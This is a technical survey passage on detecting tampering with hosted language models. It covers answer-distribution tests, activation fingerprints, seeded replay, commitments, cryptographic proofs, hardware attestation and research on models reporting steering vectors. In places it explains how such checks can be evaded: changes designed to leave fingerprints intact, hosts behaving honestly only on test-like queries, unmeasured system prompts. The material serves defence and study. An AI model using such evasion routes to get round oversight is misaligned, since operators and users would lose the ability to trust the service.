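A model often gives different answers to the same question, so one odd answer is weak evidence of tampering. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares sets of answers instead. A customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ.

Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the version that worked best, the similarity k of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token. The distance is

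MMD = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the service) − 2 × (average k between the two)

Suppose each answer is a single token, either "yes" or "no", and the reference model outputs "yes" 70% of the time and the service 60%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two service answers match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.54. The distance is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02, whereas identical models would have a distance of 0.

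Samples from identical models differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the customer can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups, recompute the distance, and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the distances from the random splits, the customer concludes that the models differ. When the models are identical, this test has a 5% risk of a false alarm.

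Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each. Their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been quantised or watermarked (made to produce text with a statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-written). It caught every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1. The most expensive single audit of a commercial service cost $0.93.

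The test also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging because it suggests that a change aimed at one subject can affect others. But this kind of fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, and an intruder's edit could be much narrower. If an edit affected only advice about chest pain, Wikipedia prompts might never reveal it.

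A test like this can't show why two sets of answers differ, but it can compare more than prose. In *AgentProv*, Wang and colleagues apply the same distance to an AI agent's choice of tools. Each test question has only a few possible choices, so any difference in how often the agent picks each one will show up with enough samples. A new preference for one tool might therefore be easier to detect than a change in the agent's prose.

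### Fingerprints of activations

If the host cooperates, a verifier can check the model's activations as well as its text. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records a fingerprint of the activations while the model writes. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest values in the last layer and their positions, and compresses them into 258 bytes. A verifier with the same weights later runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint.

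Checking an answer takes fewer computing resources than writing it because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking is three to five times faster. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes about 1% of the resources needed for writing. The saving probably depends a lot on the hardware and on how efficiently the host wrote the answer.

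TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding errors mostly affect small ones. A computer stores each value as some digits and an exponent that gives the value's rough size. The verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and rejects the answer if more than 38 do. It also compares the digits where the exponents match.

When machines with different processors and software ran the unaltered model and prompt, they never differed on more than 28 exponents. When the researchers secretly added a system prompt telling the model to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. At least 95 differed with a longer prompt advertising a vitamin supplement, and at least 125 with a different model. The method therefore accepted every unaltered answer and rejected every altered one in these tests. Computing the fingerprint for a 13-billion-weight model took the host 0.26 milliseconds per token.

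Those cases were fairly easy to detect, though. Ong and colleagues say that small changes to a prompt and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and that the margin between 8-bit and ordinary 16-bit computation is small.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on text from computers that its developers did not control. They used TOPLOC to check that text. Checkers can audit randomly chosen batches, rewarding contributors for valid ones and penalising them for invalid ones. Contributors don't know which batches will be chosen, so regular cheating is unprofitable.

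A more basic objection, from Karvonen and colleagues, is that a matching fingerprint shows only that the model produces these activations when it reads the text, not that it wrote the text. A host could write any text, run the genuine model over it, and submit the resulting fingerprint. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, where they call such checks proofs of "reconstructability".

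This objection matters more for tampering than for cost-cutting. A host that cheats to save money gains less if it has to run the expensive model anyway, although Ong and colleagues admit that it could save something by having a small model write the text and the large one only read it. An intruder who wants a particular answer has no reason to care about the extra computing cost, which the host pays.

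### Replay with a shared random seed

DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, also checks the choice of each token. It relies on a procedure that many serving engines use to make that choice. The engine adds random noise to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. A formula computes the noise from a number called the seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce it exactly.

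For each token i, the total is

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's score, g_i is the noise and T is the temperature. The verifier recomputes the totals from clean weights and the shared seed, then measures

δ = (highest total) − (total of the token the host returned)

If the host returned the token that the verifier would have chosen, δ is 0.

Suppose a model with only three tokens in its vocabulary is answering someone with chest pain, and T = 1.

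| Token | Score from clean weights | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Stay | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

An honest host returns "Go". If an intruder has edited the weights in the server's memory so that the server scores "Go" at 1.0 and "Stay" at 2.5, the totals become 1.4 and 2.7, and the server returns "Stay". The verifier's totals are 2.4 for "Go" and 1.2 for "Stay", so δ = 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Running the clean model over the altered answer would not help the intruder, because the clean model still chooses "Go" with this seed.

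A weaker edit might not change the token at this position. If the server scored "Go" at 1.8 and "Stay" at 1.4, the totals would be 2.2 and 1.6, and it would still return "Go". The verifier has to check many tokens to find the ones the edit changed.

Machines that haven't been tampered with also produce different outputs sometimes, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can depend on the processor, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always picking its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts.

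In the toy case, suppose another seed gives "Go" noise of 0.10 and "Stay" noise of 1.08. The verifier's totals are 2.10 and 2.08, so it chooses "Go". If rounding on the host's machine raises the score for "Stay" from 1.00 to 1.03, the host's total for that token is 2.11 and it honestly returns "Stay". Here δ is only 0.02. (The rounding error is exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple.)

DiFR allows for harmless differences in two ways. First, the verifier takes the host's text as given and checks each token against the ones before it. If the verifier wrote its own reply instead, a single different token could change the rest of the text. Second, the verifier runs the model on trusted machines to measure how large δ usually is when nothing is wrong. It caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens, and flags the host only if the average is higher than harmless differences would explain.

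The researchers tested this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They report that in honest setups, over 98% of tokens matched between host and verifier, except in one setup that used different software, where about 95% did. With weights cut to 4 bits, 92% to 93% matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, because one token is often far more likely than any other. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a small minority of tokens.

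That minority was enough to separate 4-bit models from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Reduced precision in the engine's stored intermediate results was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the standard method could reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when host and verifier used the same setup, but not when the researchers counted several kinds of hardware as honest. A verifier who accepts more kinds of machine also has to accept larger differences, which makes small alterations harder to detect.

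Karvonen and colleagues offer a second, more sensitive method that compares compressed activations. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the host chose the tokens, so the researchers recommend using both of their methods together for critical applications.

Replay requires the weights, the exact settings and a host that lets customers set the seed. Customers don't need to set the seed if they set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. One host's answers were close to the published model's, and another's matched the model at the reduced precision the host advertised. Two of the other three hosts were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably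 explained much of why their answers differed. But a dishonest host could run the right model when the temperature is zero and a different one otherwise.

### Changes made before the last layer

TOPLOC's fingerprint covers only the last layer. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues argue in *TensorCommitments* (2026) that it therefore misses changes that start in earlier layers and barely affect the largest final activations. They tested small disturbances to weights and activations, and prompt edits that changed the answer's meaning. Because they designed these changes to leave the fingerprint nearly intact, the tests show what a careful adversary might manage but don't measure how often TOPLOC would miss changes that weren't designed to evade it.

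Their own method has the host commit to the activations of every layer. A commitment is a short code computed from the data, and the host can't later change the data without breaking the match. The verifier then chooses layers to inspect. The host must reveal some of those layers' activations, with proof that they belong to the commitment, and the verifier recomputes them from the model's weights. Because the host commits before it knows which layers the verifier will choose, it can't prepare only those.

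The method added 0.97% to the host's computing time on a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Verification took 0.12% of the time needed to write the answer and did not need a graphics processor. The method detected 96.02% of the attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC, with the largest gain on altered prompts.

The verifier also has to decide which layers to check. Baser and colleagues favour the layers that affect the answer most, but a host that knew this could alter the other layers with no risk of being caught. Choosing layers entirely at random reduced the share of attacks that escaped detection to about 20%. However, about 11% of attacks then both escaped detection and changed the output, compared with 4% when the verifier always checked the most influential layers. Combining the two methods gives every layer some chance of being checked.

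The guarantee is still statistical. A deviation can go undetected if it is smaller than the allowance for rounding or occurs in a layer that nobody checks. The method also needs a trusted setup, a one-time preparation step involving secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge the proofs. Theseus AI Labs, where some of the researchers work, partly funded the project. An independent test against attacks that the team didn't design would be more convincing.

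### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a host ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists the three properties such a proof needs. An honest host can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement, a dishonest host can't convince the verifier of a false statement, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

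zkLLM applies this to language models. As *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) describes it, the model's owner first commits to the weights, and then uses that commitment to prove that the model computed an answer with those weights. Changing even a few weights after the commitment should make an honest-looking proof impossible. The verifier has to know that the commitment was to the right weights, however, since a proof based on weights that someone had already altered would also pass.

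The obstacle is the time it takes to make a proof. The published timings for a 13-billion-weight model are 986 and 803 seconds, but later papers disagree about what they measure. Ong and colleagues report 986 seconds to make a proof and 803 to check it. Baser and colleagues report 803 seconds to make it and about 4 to check it, which fits better with the figure from Zhou and colleagues of under 15 minutes per proof. If every token needs its own proof, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days at 803 seconds per proof.

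These proofs may continue to get faster. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's computation layer by layer and avoids the trusted setup, although a powerful enough quantum computer could break its security. Ong and colleagues point out that most of these systems also have to translate the model into simpler arithmetic, which can make its answers worse and prevents hosts from using their fast serving engines.

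### The limit of random audits

Checking every answer by replay would be expensive, so a verifier would normally check a random sample. Suppose someone has altered a fraction p of all answers, and the verifier checks n of them with a perfect test. The chance that a given answer is clean is 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one answer in a thousand is altered and the verifier checks 1,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If one in a million is altered, the same number of checks has only a 0.1% chance. To reach 95%, the verifier needs to check about 3/p answers, where p is the fraction altered. That is 3,000 answers in the first case and 3 million in the second.

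Real tests aren't perfect. If a test catches only half of the altered answers, the 63% chance of detection falls to 39%. False alarms are a bigger problem. In 1,000 checks, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unaltered answers would produce about ten false alarms, and someone would have to investigate all of them to find the one altered answer that the sample would contain on average.

Averaging over many tokens reduces false alarms, but it also dilutes rare changes. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens. On their largest model, they could not separate the mildest form of the fault from harmless differences using the ordinary average, but they detected it within 10,000 tokens when they counted only the most extreme values of δ. An edit that affects one answer in a million is far rarer than the simulated fault.

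A verifier who can guess which subject was targeted is much more likely to find an altered answer. Suppose one in a million answers is altered overall, but one in a hundred among answers to questions about chest pain. Checking 300 answers to chest-pain questions would then give a 95% chance of finding an altered one. It would make sense to concentrate audits on subjects where a false answer would do the most damage, such as medicine and national security. Preferably, the verifier would select real conversations after the host has answered them, since an intruder might make the model behave normally on obvious test questions.

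Random audits suit INTELLECT-2 because a contributor who cheats to save money has to do it often. An intruder may need to mislead only one analyst with one forecast, so a random audit could miss the tampering.

### Steering vectors and changed system prompts

None of these studies tested a steering vector, so the last column of the table is mostly inferred from how each method works. In the closest experiment, Baser and colleagues disturbed weights and activations with random noise, whereas a steering vector pushes activations consistently in one direction.

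| Method | What the verifier needs | Could it reveal a changed system prompt? | Could it reveal a steering vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Many answers and a trusted copy of the model | Yes, if it changes answers to the test prompts | Yes, if it changes answers to the test prompts |
| TOPLOC | Weights, the expected prompt and the host's fingerprints | Yes for the three added prompts tested; small edits can escape | Probably, unless the host takes the fingerprint from a clean run |
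| DiFR with a shared seed | Weights, the expected prompt, settings and the seed | Yes, if it changes enough token choices | Yes, if it changes enough token choices |
| TensorCommitments | Weights, the expected prompt and the host's commitments | Often, in the prompt attacks tested | Probably, if the verifier checks an affected layer |
| Cryptographic proof | A trusted commitment to the weights, the expected prompt and a proof for each answer | Yes, if the proof covers the whole input | Yes, because the stated computation doesn't include the vector |

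A strong vector applied to every token should be the easiest to detect. Herbster and colleagues applied one to Llama 3.3, and it made ordinary answers so much worse that a modest statistical test would probably detect it. Activation capping would be harder to detect because it often changes nothing, and a verifier might need to replay conversations in which the model had drifted out of character.

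The same applies to system prompts. A statistical test would easily have detected Grok's new instruction, which affected answers on every subject. An instruction that mattered only when someone asked about one product would go undetected unless the test included that product. Fingerprints may detect such an instruction, because an extra prompt can change the activations even when the answer stays the same.

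### Closed models and approved changes

Outsiders can't run most of these checks on a closed model. Fingerprints and replay require the weights, and a statistical comparison requires a trusted copy of the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers can only compare the service's answers with its own past answers. This can reveal that something changed, but the change may not be tampering, since developers also update their models and prompts for ordinary reasons. The comparison would also miss any change made before the first sample.

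Cryptographic proofs could detect tampering without revealing the weights, but customers can't produce them on their own. Zhou and colleagues reviewed cryptographic and hardware protections against the provider and found that all of them depend on the provider's cooperation. Hardware reports of the software running on a machine also require that cooperation.

Developers have good reason to verify their own services. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Replay should detect this kind of fault quickly, whatever the cause.

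Rinberg and colleagues propose that a provider replay its traffic on a separate, isolated server. They want to stop an intruder from smuggling out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers, but the same check would flag other departures from the expected output. An intruder who edited the weights on the main servers would have to compromise the verification server too to avoid detection. Customers would still have to trust the provider, which controls both sets of servers.

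All of these methods except comparison with past answers test a service against a specification, which states the weights, the settings and any added instructions, so they cannot detect tampering that is part of the specification. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in a footnote, where they say that their scheme gives no protection if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. If a company includes a biased system prompt in the specification, the resulting biased answers will pass. If Anthropic had used a steering vector for its hidden safeguard in Fable 5 and listed it in an internal specification, the weakened answers would have passed replay. A backdoor in the published weights would also pass, because the verifier's copy would have the same backdoor.

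## Can attested hardware and software prove that the runtime is unaltered?

Attestation tests the machine running a model, whereas replay and statistical comparison test the model's answers. The machine produces a signed report of the software it loaded, and someone elsewhere compares the report with a list of approved software. A match is good evidence that the host started the right software on genuine hardware. It doesn't prove that nothing has changed since, and it covers only what someone chose to measure.

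### From the chip to the key

Attestation starts with a secret key inside a chip, called the hardware root of trust. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes a chain in which the manufacturer vouches for each device before shipping it, the device signs claims about its own state, and a verifier checks those claims against a policy.

When the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The chip combines the measurements in a register:

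new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next component)

Suppose the register starts at 0, and a toy hash multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. If the firmware measures 12, the operating system 45 and the serving software 30, the register goes from 12 to 81 to 73. If someone alters the operating system so that it measures 46, the register ends at 76. The altered system can't erase the evidence, because the firmware measured it before it ran, and software can add to the register but can't set it back. (Real hashes are far harder to fool than this one.)

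NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* shows how a model's owner can use such a report to control a machine that belongs to someone else:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and writes a policy that lists the approved software and hardware.
2. The host starts the machine with the approved software.
3. A verifier sends the machine a nonce, a number that it uses only once.
4. The machine returns signed evidence from its main processor and its GPU. The evidence includes the nonce, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
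5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, and machines with security features turned off.
6. If everything matches, a key service sends the machine the key to the weights.
7. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

An impostor might try to get the key to the model weights by forwarding a genuine attestation report from another machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a defence in which the report contains a temporary public key. The key service encrypts the weights key with this public key, so only the machine that made the report can decrypt it.

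The policy is a weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud company and could then obtain the key with a simple edit to the policy. Presumably the same intruder could also add altered software to the approved list. The owner can avoid this by running its own key service, but then has to build and secure that service.

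### What confidential computing on GPUs adds

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is using it. The machine runs software in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the host's operating system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

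Protecting only the main processor would leave most of a language model exposed, because the GPU does most of the computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protected area to the GPU. The system encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs, and the GPU withholds its session keys until attestation succeeds. This protects the weights, prompts, activations and stored intermediate results. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the GPU also rejects any request that doesn't come through the authenticated channel, even from the host.

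With confidential computing, even an administrator with full control of the server would have to break into the protected area before editing the weights or adding a steering vector. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls trusted execution environments the only pragmatic way to protect inference currently. That seems fair, because current cryptographic proofs take minutes or longer.

Large models need many GPUs, which complicates attestation. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard published in May 2026 by the research organisation MITRE and two security companies, requires a separate report from every GPU. If one GPU fails attestation, the whole machine fails. The processor and GPU reports must also use nonces derived from the same inputs. Otherwise, a host could pair a genuine processor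 report with one from a GPU in a different machine. *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (Egan, 2025) lists efficient attestation, key management and secure connections between GPUs among the main challenges for clusters.

How far a customer can trust an attestation report also depends on who checked its signatures. Spina and colleagues distinguish between verifying a report directly against the chip maker's certificates, relying on a service run by the cloud company, and relying on one run by the chip maker. They don't rank these options, because customers trust different companies. But a customer who is worried about the cloud company has little reason to be reassured by that company's own check.

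### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's system for answering requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac combines attestation with public inspection. *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, focuses on privacy, but many of the protections it describes also make the model harder to alter.

The original servers use Apple's own chips. Each has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds the keys. A server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and it can't add code while running. Model files get the same protection against changes as the operating system. Apple also left out remote logins and debugging tools, so an engineer can't log in and alter a model, even during an outage.

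Apple records the measurements of all the software in a public, append-only log, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's attestation report against the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software matches the log can read it. Readers of Grok's published system prompts have no comparable way to check that Grok is running those prompts.

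Researchers can also download the software images, inspect them and compare them with the log. Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update came out. A release could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could examine it, although they could see from the log that it existed.

The design also makes it harder to target one person. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the part of the request that Apple's routing system can read doesn't identify the user. The device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. An intruder who controlled one server could alter some answers but would have trouble choosing whose. This could matter a lot against narrow tampering that random audits often miss, such as an attempt to mislead a particular official or analyst.

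Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, called the design exceptional but noted that Apple still needs access to unencrypted data to provide these features. Users also have to trust Apple to make the devices, design the original servers, sign the software and operate the service. If Apple approved and logged a harmful release, the automatic checks would pass, and outside researchers would have to find the problem by inspecting the image.

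In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple keeps complete control of the software and its devices will trust only software it has approved. Apple and Google also keep a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. Attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies for components that could leak user data if compromised, so one compromised manufacturer should not be enough to forge the evidence.

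Many confidential computing systems leave the host's software unchecked because their designers assume the isolation will hold. Apple includes the firmware and the host's operating system in what researchers can inspect. This design is stronger in principle, but Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

### Which model did the software load?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design in June 2025 for running models in protected environments. The protected software is a general-purpose loader, so the owner can change models without rebuilding and reapproving it. But an attestation report that identifies only the loader does not show which model is running.

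Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that ordinary attestation covers the code and configuration present when a machine starts, but the weights usually load from disk later. Tinfoil, which hosts models in protected environments, therefore computes a single hash for a specific published version of the weights and includes it in the measured configuration. The machine checks every piece of the weights against this hash as it reads them from disk. Anyone can rebuild the package from the same published weights with an open-source tool and check that the hash matches.

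The Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, attaches a model's conditions of use to the model. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved serving software and hardware evidence. The weights stay encrypted until a machine meets those conditions. OPAQUE mainly wants to protect developers who deliver valuable models to customers' own machines. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) similarly argues that moving a model onto a customer's machines changes who must verify those machines before releasing sensitive assets.

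OPAQUE's public demonstration tests only the logic of this exchange. It runs both sides in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, reports that the program released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The program did not load a model or use protected hardware.

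All 91 tests in the accompanying suite passed, but the suite also uses synthetic certificates and does not verify GPU signatures. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. That would be much better evidence, but outsiders can't reproduce it by running the public demonstration.

The specification also requires a running model to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and wipe the key. This limits how long a customer can keep using a model after the owner withdraws approval. Siddique cautions that the Python code alone can't establish that a real machine has erased the key from its memory.

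### The integrity gap

Suppose a server loads the right weights at 9:00 and produces a correct report. At 9:05, someone changes the copy in memory, as Eclypsium's researchers did in their demonstration. If a customer asks for another report at 9:10, it may still match, because an ordinary report lists what the machine measured at 9:00. The new nonce proves only that the signature is recent.

This is the integrity gap, which Spina and colleagues call the "attestation gap". They point out that a machine can pass its check at startup and then load unauthorised code or have its operating system compromised. Three kinds of protection can narrow the gap.

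| Protection | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted memory with integrity checks | Attempts to read or alter protected memory from outside | Changes made by software inside the protected area |
| Access protection | Reads and writes by devices or programs without permission | Misuse of permitted access, and changes made while the protection is off |
| Continuous monitoring | Changes to the operating system and running programs after startup | Brief changes between checks, and anything the monitor doesn't examine |

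Attestation can show whether a machine has access protection turned on. If the attestation report covered the relevant settings, a key service could refuse to release the weights to a machine left open to an attack like Eclypsium's.

For continuous monitoring, Spina and colleagues recommend a check every 60 seconds by default. Software inside the protected area looks for unexpected programs, unusual network connections and changes to important parts of the operating system. After a serious failure, the system loses its trusted status, and the customer can then stop sending data or block access to keys.

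Checking every 60 seconds can miss short changes. If someone altered a monitored component at a random moment and restored it 15 seconds later, a check would have a 25% chance of running in that time. Spina and colleagues also acknowledge that basic checks can miss some ways of redirecting the operating system's functions, and that a careful intruder could keep to the expected pattern of behaviour. These checks mostly examine the software around the model, so a permitted program that changed the weights might not trigger an alarm.

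*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the model's data every time the chip reads it from memory. The design hides short codes in the least important bits of the weights, activations and stored intermediate results. The chip recomputes each code with a secret key and discards the result if a code doesn't match. Nothing computed from the data can leave the chip until a fuller check has passed.

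For weights, each code has 36 bits, and the chip locks the key after 64 failed attempts. With the least strict setting, the chance that an altered block ever enters a computation is at most about

65 / 2^36 ≈ 1 in a billion

In simulations of the chip design, the checks added 0.41% to the time needed to read a small model's weights, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. The embedded codes made the models' predictions only slightly worse.

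The design by Qi and colleagues comes closest to closing the gap, because they assume that an intruder controls the memory and the paths into it. But host companies would need new chips to use it, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or a malicious model that someone with authority has approved.

Checking only part of the model at a time takes less computation. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system for models on users' devices, in which protected software periodically checks a few layers while the model writes. If the software chose 2 of 32 layers at random each time, an edit to one layer would have about a 28% chance of escaping 20 checks. A host could also combine attestation with replay checks, which might catch an edit through its effect on the answers.

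### What a matching report leaves open

Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and Pogorelec points out that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the key that made it.

Even a genuine attestation report only identifies the software and doesn't show that it is safe. Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of an approved program that can export the weights, and still can after attestation. Similarly, a serving engine might have an approved function for adding steering vectors on command. Its measurement would be the same whether or not anyone was using that function to bias the answers.

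People can look for such functions in the source code, but the finished program may not match the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder could add malicious code during the build. They recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties independently build the program from the same source and compare the results. NVIDIA suggests that companies can often agree on measured software without seeing each other's source code, but that sensitive uses may still need a source review or an outside audit. These checks would not reveal a backdoor in the model's weights.

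Attestation covers a system prompt or steering vector only if someone includes it in the measurements. Spina and colleagues compare the machine with a list of components declared by the operator and platform vendor, and they don't require the list to cover every byte on the system. The list could include a chat template or a steering vector stored as a file. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, has a signing format that can cover a model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer together, and a developer could presumably add the template and steering vector to the same bundle.

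System prompts are harder to cover because deployers often send them with each request, after the machine has made its report. In Private Cloud Compute, the user's device builds the request, including the prompt, so a measurement of the server's software wouldn't cover instructions that the device adds. A deployer could instead put a fixed system prompt in the measured configuration. Every edit would then change the measurement and need new approval, which would slow down edits but make secret changes much harder.

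xAI's instructions to Grok show why this matters. If the bot read its system prompt from a database that nobody measured, its servers could have produced correct attestation reports throughout the incident in May 2025.

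## Can a model notice that it is being steered?

Attestation and replay are ways to check for tampering from outside the model. Several research groups have instead asked the model whether it is being steered. After some training, a model can report most steering vectors of a familiar kind, and a few large models report a minority of them without training for the task. In this work, "noticing" means only that the model reports a change to its activations more often when there is one than when there isn't.

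### Training a model to report steering

Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to answer questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" They made steering vectors for 500 concepts, from apples to courage. In half of the detection examples, they added one vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the correct answer named its concept. The other half was a mix of prompts that suggested the wrong concept, vectors of random noise, and runs with no vector.

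They then tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. They also tried to steer five of the models towards a chosen wrong answer on 150 factual questions. The table gives the results of both tests before and after training.

| Model | Reported the vector: before | After | Gave the chosen wrong answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
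| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

The best model also named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven models raised a false alarm on clean runs, but with only 125 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. In a separate test that moved the vector to different positions in the prompt, Gemma's false alarm rate was 4% to 6%.

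Rivera and Africa explain why some vectors should be easier to detect than others. For the best possible detector of a known vector, the strength of the signal is

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ describes how much the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. If v lies along a single activation that varies independently of the others, this is just α divided by that activation's usual variation. Suppose the first activation in the toy model usually varies by 4 and the second by 0.5. A push of 2 along the first gives a signal of 0.5, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary difference between prompts. The same push along the second gives a signal of 4. The formula also predicts a fairly sharp threshold as α rises, and Gemma's detection rate went from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

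The trained models learned a narrower detector than this. One other method produced vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.86), and Gemma caught 91% of them. For three other methods, whose vectors had a similarity below 0.3, it caught between 1% and 9%. It also ignored 94% of random noise vectors, as it was trained to. This would be a flaw in a tamper alarm, since a host's customers would presumably want to know about noise in the activations too.

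To find out how the reports arise, the researchers measured the difference between steered and unsteered activations at each layer of Gemma. At layer 28, where the vectors enter, the differences for separate concepts point in different directions, and their similarity to a shared "detection direction" is only about 0.2. That similarity rises gradually to about 0.75 by layer 41. A simple rule, Δ = Av + b, predicts the final difference Δ from the vector v with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for only rescaling v.

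The researchers then skipped the layers in between and put the predicted difference straight into layer 41. The probability of a detection report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 under ordinary steering. Putting the raw vector there instead gave 0.326, slightly less than with no steering. So the layers in between seem to turn many different vectors towards one direction, which the model then converts into a "yes". The original Gemma turns vectors in a similarly regular way, but not towards a direction that produces a report.

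### Detection did not bring resistance

The last two columns of the table show that all five models were easier to steer after the training, so learning to report a vector did not help them discount it. The change was largest in Gemma, which detected vectors very well. The models became easier to steer partly because strong steering had made the original versions incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers made no sense, whereas the trained model stayed fluent and more often gave the wrong answer it was steered towards.

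The results on harmful requests are more worrying. Without steering, Qwen 32B complied with 1% of them before the training and 23% after. Steering with a compliance vector at its highest strength raised these figures to 19% and 55%. The training therefore made the model less safe even without steering, and also more sensitive to the vector, which added 18 points before training and 32 after.

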